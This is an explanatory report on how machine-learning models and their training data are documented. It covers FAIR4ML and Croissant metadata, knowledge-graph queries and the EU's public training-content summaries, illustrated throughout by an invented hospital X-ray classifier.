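The `@context` block defines four abbreviations. `schema:name` is short for the schema.org address that ends in "name" and defines that term. `fair4ml` works the same way. Its address opens as a web page in a browser, and a program can request the definitions in JSON-LD, as Castro and colleagues explain in the project's notes. `spdx` refers to a public list of standard licences. `ex` is a placeholder for invented identifiers, where a real hospital would use DOIs.

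In the next two lines, `@id` gives the classifier's identifier, which can be used in any other record to refer to it, and `@type` gives its class, `MLModel`.

The next five properties come from schema.org. The name and version are plain text. The author is an identifier because one clerk might write "Hospital A" and another "Hospital A, Radiology", which software would count as two authors. The licence is an identifier for the same reason. The square brackets mark the keywords as a list, which here has two items.

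The lines from `mlTask` onward are new. `mlTask` gives the task as "binary classification", a yes-or-no decision. `fineTunedFrom` names the public image model that A trained further. `trainedOn` and `testedOn` name two sets of X-rays, and the images can stay closed. Unlike the datasets field on Hugging Face, these two properties accept an identifier from any repository.

The last two lines are ordinary sentences. The record would have been just as valid if A's staff had left out the sentence about older men.

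Nothing in the record identifies the version of FAIR4ML that A followed. The `fair4ml` abbreviation stands for the same address in all versions, so a later reader has to guess the version from the date or the properties.

### A search across records

Software breaks such a record into statements, each with a subject, a property and a value. In one statement, the classifier is the subject, `trainedOn` is the property and the training X-rays are the value. Statements from different records connect wherever they share an identifier. If the public image model also has a record, `fineTunedFrom` connects its statements to A's. The resulting network is called a knowledge graph, and people search it with a query language, usually SPARQL.

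Suppose Hospital B wants a chest X-ray model under a licence it can accept, and only if somebody has tested the model on data from outside the developers' own institution. With the same abbreviations declared first, the query is:

```
SELECT ?model WHERE {
  ?model  schema:keywords      "chest X-ray" ;
          schema:license       spdx:Apache-2.0 ;
          schema:author        ?developer ;
          fair4ml:evaluatedOn  ?data .
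  ?data   schema:creator       ?owner .
  FILTER (?owner != ?developer)
}
```

Each word with a question mark is a blank for the software to fill. The software looks for a model with the right keyword and licence, follows `evaluatedOn` to a dataset, and keeps the model only if the model and the dataset have different creators.

The answer is split between two records. The model's record names the dataset, and the dataset's record, which somebody else may have written, names its creator. A model card might contain the sentence "we also tested the model on images from City Hospital", but a person at B would have to open every card to find it.

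The query would not return Hospital A's classifier, because A has tested it only on its own X-rays. It would also miss models that had an outside test but whose developers left the field empty, and B could not tell from the query whether a missing model lacked an outside test or only a record of one. A model with the keyword "chest radiograph" would be missed too. For the models returned, B would learn that an outside test took place but not how well the model performed.

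In materials science, Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin (2026) built a fuller graph, described in *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models*. It covers 49 versions of models from 31 families, all of which predict how atoms interact. Queries on the graph can find the most common training datasets and compare architectures. The team also plotted each model's error against its number of parameters and found that larger models tended to be more accurate. They wrote their own vocabulary, which can record scores, instead of using FAIR4ML.

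### Properties that link and properties that hold text

The thirteen new properties fall into three groups by the type of value they expect.

| Expected value | Properties (draft 0.0.1) |
|---|---|
| Another object with its own record | `trainedOn`, `validatedOn`, `testedOn`, `evaluatedOn`, `fineTunedFrom`, `sharedBy` |
| Text, or a term from a published list (for `intendedUse`, also a web address) | `mlTask`, `modelCategory`, `intendedUse` |
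| Text only | `modelRisks`, `ethicalLegalSocial`, `hasCO2eEmissions`, `usageInstructions` |

The `trainedOn` property holds an identifier. A program can request the record at that identifier, read how many images the dataset has and who made it, and continue to the next record. It can also compare identifiers. If `trainedOn` and `testedOn` hold the same one, the developers have probably tested the model on its own training data, and a program could flag this for every model in a catalogue.

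In `modelRisks`, the program finds plain text. It can store the text, display it and search it for a word, but the text has no links to follow or structured values to compare. A search for "older men" would miss Hospital A's warning, which says "men over 60".

`hasCO2eEmissions` records a quantity, but the draft expects text with the unit included, such as "10 tonnes". Another developer may write "10,000 kg" for the same amount, and software that compares the two as text will treat them as different. Sorting alphabetically would also put "10 tonnes" before "2 kg". During the drafting, one contributor suggested accepting numbers as well, to match a similar property in schema.org, but version 0.0.1 accepts only text. In *MRM3*, Čop, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025) designed a competing schema that includes energy use and carbon footprint in the machine-readable record. They tested it on 22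 models that locate wireless devices, trained on four datasets, and produced a graph of 113 objects and 199 relations.

The usefulness of the properties in the middle row depends on whether the author enters plain text or a term from a published list. "Binary classification" as plain text matches only records with exactly the same words. A term from a published list has an identifier, so records that use it match even when their authors use different wording or languages.

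Language models can now extract metadata from prose, and Beer and colleagues built their graph that way. They gave a language model the paper and a short data file for each materials model, along with a list of questions, and had it fill in the fields. For every extracted fact, the language model also had to supply a quotation or a location in the document as evidence, which the graph stores next to the fact. For example, the entry that one model has seven layers points to a table in the paper's appendix. Hospital B might reasonably accept extracted facts for a first search and check the evidence for the few models it likes. However, extraction can't recover anything the developers never wrote down.

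FAIR4ML specifies the type of value expected for each property but does not enforce it, so anyone can type "our X-rays" into `trainedOn` instead of linking to a dataset. People enforce such rules with a separate language called SHACL. One of Beer and colleagues' rules required every pretraining run, the first and broadest stage of training, to name at least one dataset. The first version of the entry for the model AlchemBERT named none. The software reported the gap, a language model went back to the sources and added a dataset, and the entry passed. Such a rule can establish that a link exists, but not that it leads to the right dataset, and Beer and colleagues warn that passing every check does not guarantee a complete or correct graph.

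### Compared with the nine sections of a model card

The table sets draft 0.0.1 against the sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018.

| Card section | Properties in FAIR4ML 0.0.1 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | `name`, `version`, `author`, `dateCreated`, `license`, `modelCategory`, `citation` | Carries over, mostly in separate fields |
| Intended use | `intendedUse` | Carries over, but with no separate field for uses the developers rule out |
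| Factors | None | Disappears |
| Metrics | None | Disappears, along with the decision threshold |
| Evaluation data | `testedOn`, `evaluatedOn` | Becomes links; the reasons for choosing the data have no field |
| Training data | `trainedOn`, `validatedOn` | Becomes links |
| Quantitative analyses | None | Disappears |
| Ethical considerations | `ethicalLegalSocial`, `modelRisks` | Shrinks to free text |
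| Caveats and recommendations | None | Disappears as a section; authors can put caveats in `modelRisks` |
| Not in the 2018 card | `identifier`, `fineTunedFrom`, `sharedBy`, `hasCO2eEmissions`, hardware and software requirements | New |

FAIR4ML improves most on model cards in recording a model's origins. A card may name the base model somewhere in a paragraph, while FAIR4ML gives an identifier that links to another record. The new fields for memory, processor and operating system also cover a question on B's list that the 2018 card mostly left out.

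The three sections that are lost completely (factors, metrics and quantitative analyses) are the ones a developer needs for disaggregated evaluation. Hospital A's lower sensitivity for older men has no separate field. It is in the record only because the hospital's staff put a summary, without the numbers, in `modelRisks`.

The two text fields for risks and ethics also overlap. `modelRisks` is for "risks and biases", while `ethicalLegalSocial` covers ethical, legal and social considerations. A bias against older patients could go in either. The word "risks" also confused one contributor to the draft, who asked whether it meant malware.

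A record can still link to information it lacks. CodeMeta's `readme` property holds the address of a readme file, and on Hugging Face the readme file is the model card. If Hospital A adds this property, B can find the classifier through the record, then open the card for the results by group. Castro and colleagues introduce the CodeMeta properties as a way to point to a model's code repository, but the list in 0.0.1 has no property for the repository itself. It only has properties for things such as the readme, the installation instructions and the page for bug reports.

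### The missing score

A record under draft 0.0.1 can include the name of the dataset on which A tested its classifier, but it can include the 90% sensitivity only as free text. The metadata header on Hugging Face is better for this because it can hold a score with its metric and test.

The gap was deliberate, at least for the first draft. Several contributors wanted to store each metric together with its value. They considered two formats but postponed the decision. A line of text such as "Precision: 0.8" is easier to write, but separate fields for the metric and the number would let software rank models by their results. In the project's notes after 0.0.1, Castro and colleagues list metrics and evaluation results among the plans for later releases, along with external validation, the process that generated the model, and hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training, such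 as the learning rate).

Castro and colleagues published version 0.1.0 on 28 October 2024, with a changelog and three additional named authors. Later descriptions suggest that FAIR4ML has gained terms for results. In *A Survey on Metadata for Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (November 2025), Gesese, Chen and colleagues wrote that it has precise terms for evaluation metrics. Castro, the schema's first author, is a co-author of that survey. Beer and colleagues also mention classes and properties for evaluation metrics. Neither description names the terms, so both could be loose references to `evaluatedOn`. A hospital that wants to publish scores in FAIR4ML would need to check the field list of the release it uses, and software written for 0.0.1 may not recognise any newer terms.

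A score needs to be an object linked to the model, with several properties of its own, rather than a single "accuracy" field. For B to interpret Hospital A's 90%, the record would have to state the metric (sensitivity), the dataset, the decision threshold and the group of patients. The 85% for men over 60 is a separate result, with the same metric, dataset and threshold but a different group.

In rough outline, Beer and colleagues' vocabulary has an evaluation run that connects one version of a model to a task and produces a benchmark result, which collects the individual metrics. It also has entries for single predictions, each with the input, the predicted value and the correct value, so anyone can recalculate a metric for any part of the test set. If Hospital A published such entries for its 2,000 test patients, with age and sex, B could work out the 85% without waiting for A to report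 it. But publishing them would put patients' privacy at risk, a problem materials scientists don't have.

### Scoring a model's metadata

Grading a record can show how much it lacks. FAIRshake is a website where people score digital objects against lists of criteria called rubrics. Its *FAIR for Machine Learning Models* rubric, connected to NFDI4DataScience, has 27 metrics. A program called F-UJI checks some of them automatically, a person judges the rest, and the two sets of results form one score. Most of the manual metrics take a yes, a no or something in between.

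The rubric is more detailed than the 2016 principles, which end at R1.3. It continues to R1.7 with requirements specific to machine learning. The table compares some of the rubric's metrics with what a complete FAIR4ML 0.0.1 record could contain.

| Metric in the rubric | Could a FAIR4ML 0.0.1 record meet it? |
|---|---|
| I1: a formal language for the metadata | Yes, through JSON-LD |
| I3: links to related objects | Yes, for instance `fineTunedFrom` and `trainedOn` |
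| R1.1: licence | Yes |
| R1.2: how the model came about | Partly: author, dates, base model and data, but not the software that trained it |
| R1.3: type of model | Yes, in `modelCategory` |
| R1.4: data for training, validation and testing | Yes |
| R1.4: how the developers collected the data | Only in the dataset's own record |
| R1.6: hyperparameters | No field |
| R1.7: training process | No field |
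| R1.7: evaluation | No field for results |

Most of the fields missing from the first FAIR4ML draft earn credit under this rubric. An author can still pass by describing the training and results in free text, but then a person has to find and judge the passage.

For the last row, FAIRshake's *ML model evaluation* calls for "all notable indicators", with the confusion matrix, the F1 score and the area under the curve as examples. A confusion matrix is the table of right and wrong answers. For Hospital A it would hold 360 cases of pneumonia found and 40 missed, and 160 false alarms against 1,440 correct all-clears. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are right:

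F1 = 2 × 360 / (2 × 360 + 160 + 40) = 720 / 920 = 0.78

None of the examples is a result by group, so Hospital A could receive a yes for its overall figures alone.

There is little evidence on how the rubric works in practice. FAIRshake lists six objects under it, all from language processing. They include the language models RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, two German models, and a code repository for a network that predicts how sentences are related. Six objects are too few to tell whether two assessors would give the same model the same score, or whether models with high scores are easier to reuse.

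### Adoption by 2026

FAIR4ML is still young. According to project notes written after the first draft, it had no stable release suitable for the public. Gesese and colleagues gave the schema full marks for relevance, precise meaning and alignment with FAIR, but none for adoption or maturity.

The clearest user of FAIR4ML so far is MLentory, a search registry that, according to Quinones Virgen (2025), collects metadata from Hugging Face and OpenML and converts it to FAIR4ML. This is weak evidence of wider demand, because the registry comes from ZB MED, the German life sciences information centre where Castro works, and ZB MED's *About MLentory* still carries a beta label. A model can now have a FAIR4ML record without its developers doing anything, but that record can contain only what they had already put on the original site.

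In July 2026 Castro, Garijo and Daniel Katz, also an author of version 0.1.0, presented the schema at an online meeting. ZB MED's announcement, *Research Data Alliance & FAIR4ML, a vocabulary to describe AI models* (2026), promised two use cases from early adopters but did not name them. It also acknowledged that machine-readable metadata for AI models is "not often provided" and that descriptions remain buried in readme files, tables and articles. By then the schema was aligned with Croissant, the equivalent format for datasets, which matters because four of the new properties in 0.0.1 link to datasets.

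Other groups have written their own schemas. The Inesdata project's vocabulary for datasets and models builds on schema.org and CodeMeta, as FAIR4ML does, and aims to stay compatible with FAIR4ML. Beer and colleagues knew of FAIR4ML but wrote a new schema in 2026. They wanted to recommend models to materials scientists, which requires details of architecture, training settings, variants and individual predictions, and they left alignment with existing vocabularies for later. That was reasonable for a single field where everyone uses the same leaderboard. But each additional vocabulary adds records that Hospital B's query will miss until somebody maps the properties of one schema to those of the other.

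## How training and evaluation data are recorded

A model's score can be worthless if the model was trained on the test data, so it matters which of FAIR4ML's four dataset properties an author uses for each dataset. The table applies the four properties to the invented pneumonia classifier.

| Property | Data at Hospital A (invented) | What a high score on these data tells Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
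| `trainedOn` | X-rays that A used to adjust the weights | Very little, because a model can memorise its examples |
| `validatedOn` | X-rays that A used to choose between versions | Somewhat more, but the winning version's score is too high |
| `testedOn` | X-rays that A set aside until the end | How well the classifier does on new patients at Hospital A |
| `evaluatedOn` | None so far | How well it does on other data, such as another hospital's |

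The validation score is too high because the best-scoring version is partly lucky. Suppose A trains 20 versions, each of which would find 85% of pneumonia cases in the long run, and tests them on the same 100 validation patients with pneumonia. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best of them will find about 91 cases. Real versions share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller. If A then enters the validation set under `testedOn` and reports 91%, B will expect a detection rate about six points higher than it gets.

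Draft 0.0.1 of the schema does little to prevent such a mix-up. Castro and colleagues define `trainedOn` as the data used for "training and optimization", which arguably includes data used to choose between versions of a model. Their explanation of `validatedOn` describes the training set, apparently by mistake.

### When training and test data overlap

Overlap between training and test data is harder to notice, because every entry in the record can be correct. Hospitals X-ray very sick patients repeatedly, so suppose A has several images of many patients. Its staff shuffle the images and split them into a training set and a test set. No image is in both sets, but half of the 400 test patients with pneumonia have another X-ray in the training set.

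| Test patients with pneumonia (invented) | Number | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| New to the classifier | 200 | 164 | 82% |
| All | 400 | 360 | 90% |

The classifier has partly learned to recognise individual patients. Nearly all of B's patients will be new to it, so B should expect it to detect at most 82% of cases. It would then miss at least 18 in every 100, rather than the 10 that A reports.

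A's FAIR4ML record would list different identifiers under `trainedOn` and `testedOn`, so a program that compares them would not detect patients who appear in both datasets. Comparing the files would also miss them, because two X-rays of one patient are different files. A's staff would have to compare patient numbers or, better, divide the data by patient from the start.

Merging data from many sources makes the problem worse. Campolongo and colleagues warn that each transfer tends to weaken the record of where the data came from, which makes test data more likely to end up in training. Researchers then have to match images by appearance with perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar fingerprints.

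### From a paragraph to a Croissant record

A model card can describe how the data were split in one sentence, such as "we split the images by patient". It can also record why the dataset excludes children, or how two radiologists settled their disagreements about a label. But a program can't use this prose to load the dataset or check that its files haven't changed.

Croissant covers that part. It is a JSON-LD format for describing datasets, built on schema.org and maintained by MLCommons, a consortium for machine learning standards. `trainedOn` accepts a link to a Croissant record. The current version is 1.1, which MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines. A small record for A's training data could look like this, after the standard `@context` block that MLCommons supplies:

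```
  "@id": "https://example.org/xrays-training",
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "conformsTo": "http://mlcommons.org/croissant/1.1",
  "name": "hospital-a-xrays-training",
  "description": "Chest X-rays of adults, labelled for pneumonia",
  "license": "https://example.org/xray-terms",
  "url": "https://example.org/xrays",
  "creator": {"@type": "Organization",
              "@id": "https://example.org/hospital-a"},
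  "datePublished": "2026-03-02",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "labels.csv",
    "contentUrl": "https://example.org/labels.csv",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv",
    "sha256": "(64 characters)"
  }],
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "xrays",
    "field": [{
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "xrays/machine",
      "description": "Portable or fixed X-ray machine",
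      "dataType": "sc:Text",
      "source": {
        "fileObject": {"@id": "labels.csv"},
        "extract": {"column": "machine"}
      }
    }]
  }]
```

The first line holds the identifier that A's model record gives under `trainedOn`. `conformsTo` states the format version, which A's FAIR4ML record lacked. Every field from `conformsTo` to `datePublished` is mandatory, and so is `distribution`. B's search compared the creator's identifier with the model's author.

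`distribution` lists the files. The `sha256` value is a checksum calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if even one character is altered. A real record would also list the image archive, which could still require a login.

`recordSet` describes what is inside the files. Here it has one field, the type of X-ray machine, which a program should read from the column "machine" in the table of labels. This field would be valuable to B because it shows that A knows which machine took each image and could split its results by machine. A could also attach summary statistics to a field, such as the number of images from each machine, without releasing any images.

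Croissant can also mark splits, meaning which records are for training, validation and testing. MLCommons illustrates this with COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs whose file names begin with "train", "val" or "test". A program that needs only the validation photographs can use the Croissant metadata to identify which archive to download. If A published all its X-rays as one dataset, a split field next to a patient number would let anyone with access check for the overlap described above.

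### Provenance and the responsible-AI extension

Version 1.1 added what MLCommons (2026) calls "machine-actionable provenance". Authors can use properties from PROV-O, a web standard for describing origins, to state that one dataset derives from another, what process produced a file, and who is responsible for it. They can do this for a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. A could record which radiologist labelled each X-ray, and B could check whether one of them called pneumonia far more often than the rest.

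The *Croissant RAI Specification* (MLCommons, 2024) extends Croissant with 20 properties for responsible AI (RAI). They cover how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data, who the labellers were, and the data's known biases and limits. One example describes a set of satellite images of wildfire burn scars. Its `dataCollection` entry records that people filtered out cloudy scenes by hand, so a user can guess that a model trained on the images may perform poorly on cloudy ones.

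Nineteen of the 20 properties take plain text, so they have the same weakness as FAIR4ML's `modelRisks`. People also enter information under the wrong property. Even the burn-scar example lists the number and size of the images under `dataCollectionType`, which is meant for terms such as "Web Scraping" or "Surveys".

### Producing the records automatically

Croissant is far more widespread than FAIR4ML. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that co-wrote version 1.1, counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face alone. Hugging Face generates this metadata from the uploaded files, so a hospital that is not allowed to upload its patients' X-rays cannot get metadata for them this way.

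Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Baker*, present a tool that runs on the data owner's own computer. It works in four steps:

1. It finds every file in a folder and calculates its size and checksum.
2. It passes each file to a reader for that format.
3. The reader extracts the structure, such as column names, data types or image dimensions. For DICOM, the usual format for hospital images, it reads only the header and never loads the picture.
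4. The tool assembles the record and validates it.

The process uses no language model, so the same files always produce the same structure. People enter the description, licence and creator by hand. Processing a full copy of MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records, took 13.3 seconds on a laptop.

The team compared the output with records or standards that others had written:

| Material | Result |
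|---|---|
| 25 datasets from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference | Valid records for 24; matching data types in 97.9% of 235 shared fields |
| 55 datasets from Open Targets, a drug research project | All 819 field names; matching types in 97.4% |
| Sample patient records in FHIR, a health data format | Matching types in 97.8% of 406 fields |
| DICOM images | All 48 field identifiers found in the official dictionary |

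All 21 mismatches in the Open Targets data were columns of whole numbers that the original authors had described as decimals, so the tool was probably right. But these percentages mostly concern whether a column holds text, a date or a number, not whether the record contains what a user needs to know. Al Attrach and colleagues say that prose documentation is still needed to explain how the data were collected and who was eligible.

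That information is usually in a paper, if it exists at all. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can extract it. They gathered 602 papers about datasets and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in 30 Croissant fields for each, including the 20 from the responsible-AI extension. Then 22 annotators checked the answers for 102 of the papers, with at least three ratings per field. The team used 88 of these papers to compare 24 extraction systems.

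The best-ranked system, a single request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole paper, scored 0.709 out of 1. Designs that divided the work among several steps or agents scored between 0.566 and 0.652 with the same model. They left 11% to 15% of the documented responsible-AI fields empty, compared with 2.4% for the single request. The tests didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so 0.709 is unlikely to be the limit. The reference answers started as output from a related Claude model, which may slightly favour Claude models.

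Among the ratings that found fault with the original answers, 43% concerned incomplete answers, about a fifth concerned information in the wrong field, and under 10% concerned fabrication. Some fields confused the annotators too. They couldn't agree on a dataset's "publisher", which might be the website that hosts it, the conference where the paper appeared or the authors' university.

The study also found that dataset papers documented 64% of the 30 fields on average. More than 90% of papers mentioned uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period or described missing data. Extraction tools cannot recover these details from papers that omit them.

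### Conditions that a program can enforce

Hospital A might allow research on its X-rays but forbid commercial use. Version 1.1 can record this in `usageInfo` and recommends two existing vocabularies. DUO has ready-made terms for health data, such as "General Research Use", and ODRL can combine permissions with restrictions. Such a policy is easy to get wrong. In one of MLCommons' own examples, the explanation says general research is permitted, while the code permits "Health or Medical or Biomedical Use".

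Recording a condition does not yet enforce it. Chernov (2026), in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*, points out that Croissant 1.1 does not define how software should decide on a request, or what it should do with a condition it doesn't understand. Two programs could read the same record and reach opposite answers while both following the standard.

Chernov's profile lets a dataset's owner list the permitted operations and the conditions for each. A condition can test only for a minimum, a maximum, equality, membership of a list, or whether a value is present. For example, the owner of a set of X-rays could permit training only once the images have passed quality control. If the software cannot evaluate a condition, it must refuse the request. It also keeps a log of what it checked.

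Chernov tried the profile on three dataset descriptions from a working bioinformatics pipeline, where it added about 12 microseconds to a decision that took 119. On a larger artificial set, 552 decisions were the same whether the policy was written in the profile's own terms, in ODRL or in the original format. However, the profile cannot identify who is asking, and a refusal affects only software that checks the profile, so somebody who already has the files can ignore it.

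### What the records miss

The first gap is preprocessing. `trainedOn` names the data after preprocessing, and FAIR4ML 0.0.1 has no property for the raw data or the preprocessing steps. If A's staff removed blurred X-rays before splitting the data, the 90% applies only to clear ones, but B's emergency department takes many blurred ones. Croissant has a text field for preprocessing, but it was one of the fields on which Arda and colleagues' annotators agreed least.

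The data used to train a base model often can't be traced. A can describe its own X-rays, but most of what its classifier learned about images came from the public base model. `fineTunedFrom` links to that model's record, but if its developers declared no dataset, as is common, the record won't identify the training data. This could make even B's own test unreliable. If B once contributed X-rays to a public collection and the base model's developers trained on it, some of B's test images would already have been used in training.

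Datasets also change after training. Suppose a patient withdraws consent and A deletes the image. The checksum no longer matches, so B can tell that the archive differs from the one A used, but it cannot recover the old one. The classifier also retains whatever it learned from the deleted X-ray. Croissant marks datasets that are meant to change as "live", and MLCommons advises against giving checksums for files that are still growing and against raising the version number for routine additions. A live dataset's name and version therefore don't identify the data a model learned from unless the developers also record the date. If a dataset disappears entirely, at best only its metadata remains.

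All of this depends on developers being willing to describe their data. The system cards for the largest models show that the companies behind them are mostly unwilling to do so.

### The EU's public summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers of open models, to publish a summary of the content used for training. Separate documents for regulators and for firms that build on a model are not public. The rule would not cover Hospital A's classifier, because it performs only one task.

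The template comes with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, and has three parts:

- general information about the provider, the model, and the types and amounts of data
- the sources: public datasets, licensed and other private data, web crawling, user data, and synthetic data from other models
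- processing, mainly how the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content

The template is deliberately coarse. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens (pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more, so the middle box spans a factor of 10,000. They don't have to disclose the proportions of the mix or list individual works, and they must name third parties' private datasets only if those are already publicly known. For crawled data, providers must name the websites in the top 10% by amount of content, though small companies may stop at the top 5% or 1,000 sites. A company that modifies someone else's model names the original and reports only the data it added, so its summary still doesn't describe the data used to train the original.

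OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed example of the form. OpenAI ticked the highest box for text, images, audio and video. It disclosed training on conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings, and on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The only public dataset it named is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. In the field for the most relevant website names, OpenAI listed only kinds of sites, such as "legal and government resources". The form has no field for test data. Benchmark writers cannot tell from the summary whether their questions were in the training data. This is the same overlap problem as at Hospital A, on a much larger scale.

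The best record of who has published is AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin. It lists 80 summaries, twice as many as in early August 2026, when enforcement began, and 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have one but apparently don't. The missing ones include versions of Gemini, Claude and IBM's Granite. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness:

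| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades are the judgement of one group that campaigns for more disclosure, but the evaluation notes are public.

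### Why developers withhold detail

Developers' main argument against detailed disclosure is trade secrecy, and the law partly allows for it. The European Commission stressed that the law requires a summary, not a technical inventory. It wanted to protect commercially sensitive information about data sources and how companies select their data. A competitor who knew the exact mix could copy something that took much money and experimentation to find. The Commission also reasoned that owners of licensed works need less from the summary because they signed the contracts. Hospital A's reason for withholding details would instead be its patients' privacy.

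Critics reply that the published summaries withhold far more than secrecy requires. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl without stating which of its dated releases they used, so nobody can look up which pages were included. Publishers can therefore learn almost nothing from the summaries about whether a company trained on their articles. Phrases such as "may use" also leave it unclear whether a company took a particular step. The summaries were hard to find, and the lab came across some of them only by accident.

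Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their mix of data secret. Their case for withholding which Common Crawl release they used is much weaker, because naming it would reveal little about how they filtered the pages. The case for withholding website names falls between the two, but the Commission had already weighed secrecy against disclosure when it decided to require them. The top grades show that fuller answers are possible, though they went mostly to small or publicly funded developers of open models, who have less to lose by giving them. For sites outside the required list, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they crawled a site. Fines for an inadequate summary can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and according to the lab, the EU's AI Office is now investigating compliance.

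## How intended use, risks and ethical considerations are recorded

Even with a full record of the training data, Hospital B would not know what Hospital A built its classifier for or what A's staff thought could go wrong. Authors often put all of this under one heading, such as "limitations", but it consists of four kinds of statement. In the invented case they might be:

- **Intended use**, the job the developers had in mind. The classifier orders a radiologist's queue, so that likely pneumonia comes first.
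- **Out-of-scope use**, a job that somebody might try but that the developers advise against, such as reading X-rays of children.
- **Known limitations**, weaknesses that remain even in the intended use. The classifier misses more pneumonia in men over 60 than in younger men.
- **Ethical considerations**, such as whether it is acceptable for older men to wait longer, and whether patients agreed to the use of their X-rays.

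B would act differently on each. It shouldn't run the classifier on children, but it can work around a limitation, for instance by moving older men up the queue by hand. B's ethics board would have to decide whether the longer waits are acceptable.

| | What the 2018 model card asks | Property in FAIR4ML 0.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Which tasks and which users did the developers have in mind? | `intendedUse` |
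| Out-of-scope use | Which similar tasks might people try, and would another model suit them better? | None |
| Known limitations | Whom did the tests leave out, and what should people test next? | `modelRisks` |
| Ethical considerations | Who might come to harm, how likely and how serious is it, and what did the developers do about it? | `ethicalLegalSocial`, partly `modelRisks` |

Castro and colleagues define `intendedUse` as information that helps users decide whether a model suits "their experimental problem or own use case". There is no separate property for out-of-scope uses, so authors have to record them in this field or in `modelRisks`. If an author writes "not for children" under `intendedUse`, a simple word search for models for children will return that model, because the software matches "children" and ignores "not". With a separate property, software could exclude such models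 automatically.

### A vague entry and a usable one

The table shows two ways in which Hospital A could fill in the same four parts.

| | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "For pneumonia detection in clinical settings" | "Orders the reading queue for chest X-rays of adults, taken on fixed or portable digital machines. A radiologist still reads every image." |
| Out-of-scope use | "Not for critical decisions" | "Not for sending patients home without a radiologist's reading. Not for anyone under 18, because we had no X-rays of children." |
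| Known limitations | "May contain biases" | "Found 85 of 100 pneumonias in men over 60 and in women under 60, but 95 of 100 in younger men and older women. We have not compared fixed with portable machines, or tested at another hospital." |
| Ethical considerations | "Users should consider the ethical implications" | "A low score can delay treatment. Hospitals should set a maximum wait for images with low scores." |

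The vague entries would fit almost any medical model, so B learns nothing from them. B can check the usable entries against its own routine. For example, if B has no radiologist at night, it can't use the classifier during those hours in the way A intended.

The harm a mistake does also depends on the intended use. In A's test, 40 of the 1,480 patients who got an all-clear had pneumonia. If a radiologist reads every image, those 40 wait longer. If B sends home everyone with an all-clear, those 40 go untreated, although the model and its error rate are the same.

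### What published sections contain

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, studied what developers had written by about the end of 2023. They collected 2,347 model cards and readme files, 1,869 of them from the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and the rest from GitHub, and searched them for words such as "fairness" and "responsibility". They grouped documents with nearly identical passages and kept one from each group. After removing false hits, they had 265 documents. The first author, supervised by colleagues, gave each relevant passage a short label, or code, and the team sorted the 81 codes into six themes.

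| Theme | Share of the 265 documents |
|---|---|
| How the model may misbehave, for instance through biased, offensive or false output | 49% |
| Terms of use, out-of-scope uses and deliberate misuse | 49% |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 43% |
| Other matters, including disclaimers | 39% |
| References to other material | 32% |
| Problems in the data | 28% |

Only 27% of the 265 documents mentioned an out-of-scope use. The share among all models would be much lower, because these documents had already passed a search for ethical content. About half of the mentions ruled out critical tasks, such as safety-critical systems or decisions about a person's job.

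Most of the documents that discussed misbehaviour (75%) mentioned it only briefly, while 19% gave an example and 6% reported test results. Among statements about bias, the largest group (38%) did not specify the kind, and the next largest (22%) concerned gender. A few cards gave much more detail. The card for the language model albert-base-v2, for example, includes code that shows how the model's predictions differ for men and women. About a third of the documents that offered advice to users gave a concrete direction, such as filtering the model's inputs. The rest gave only abstract advice, such as telling users to test for safety themselves.

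In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with the requirements in ethics guidelines. They found 83 suitable guideline papers in five literature databases, drew five at random from each database, and added the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI, for a total of 26 guidelines. They also analysed three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards (including Gao's) and ten actual cards. Five of the cards came from 22 praised in the earlier studies, and five from the top 30 trending models on Hugging Face in early 2025.

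They coded this material in three rounds. In each round, one author did most of the work and a second reviewed the codes and themes for clarity. This produced a list of 43 requirements, each scored by whether a source mentions it. The five praised cards together covered 13 of them, and the five trending cards covered 11. By their counts, 28 of the 43 appear in none of the ten cards.

| What the documentation should explain | Guidelines that ask for it (of 26) | Cards that cover it (of 10) |
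|---|---|---|
| How the model's predictions can be explained, and to whom | 21 | 0 |
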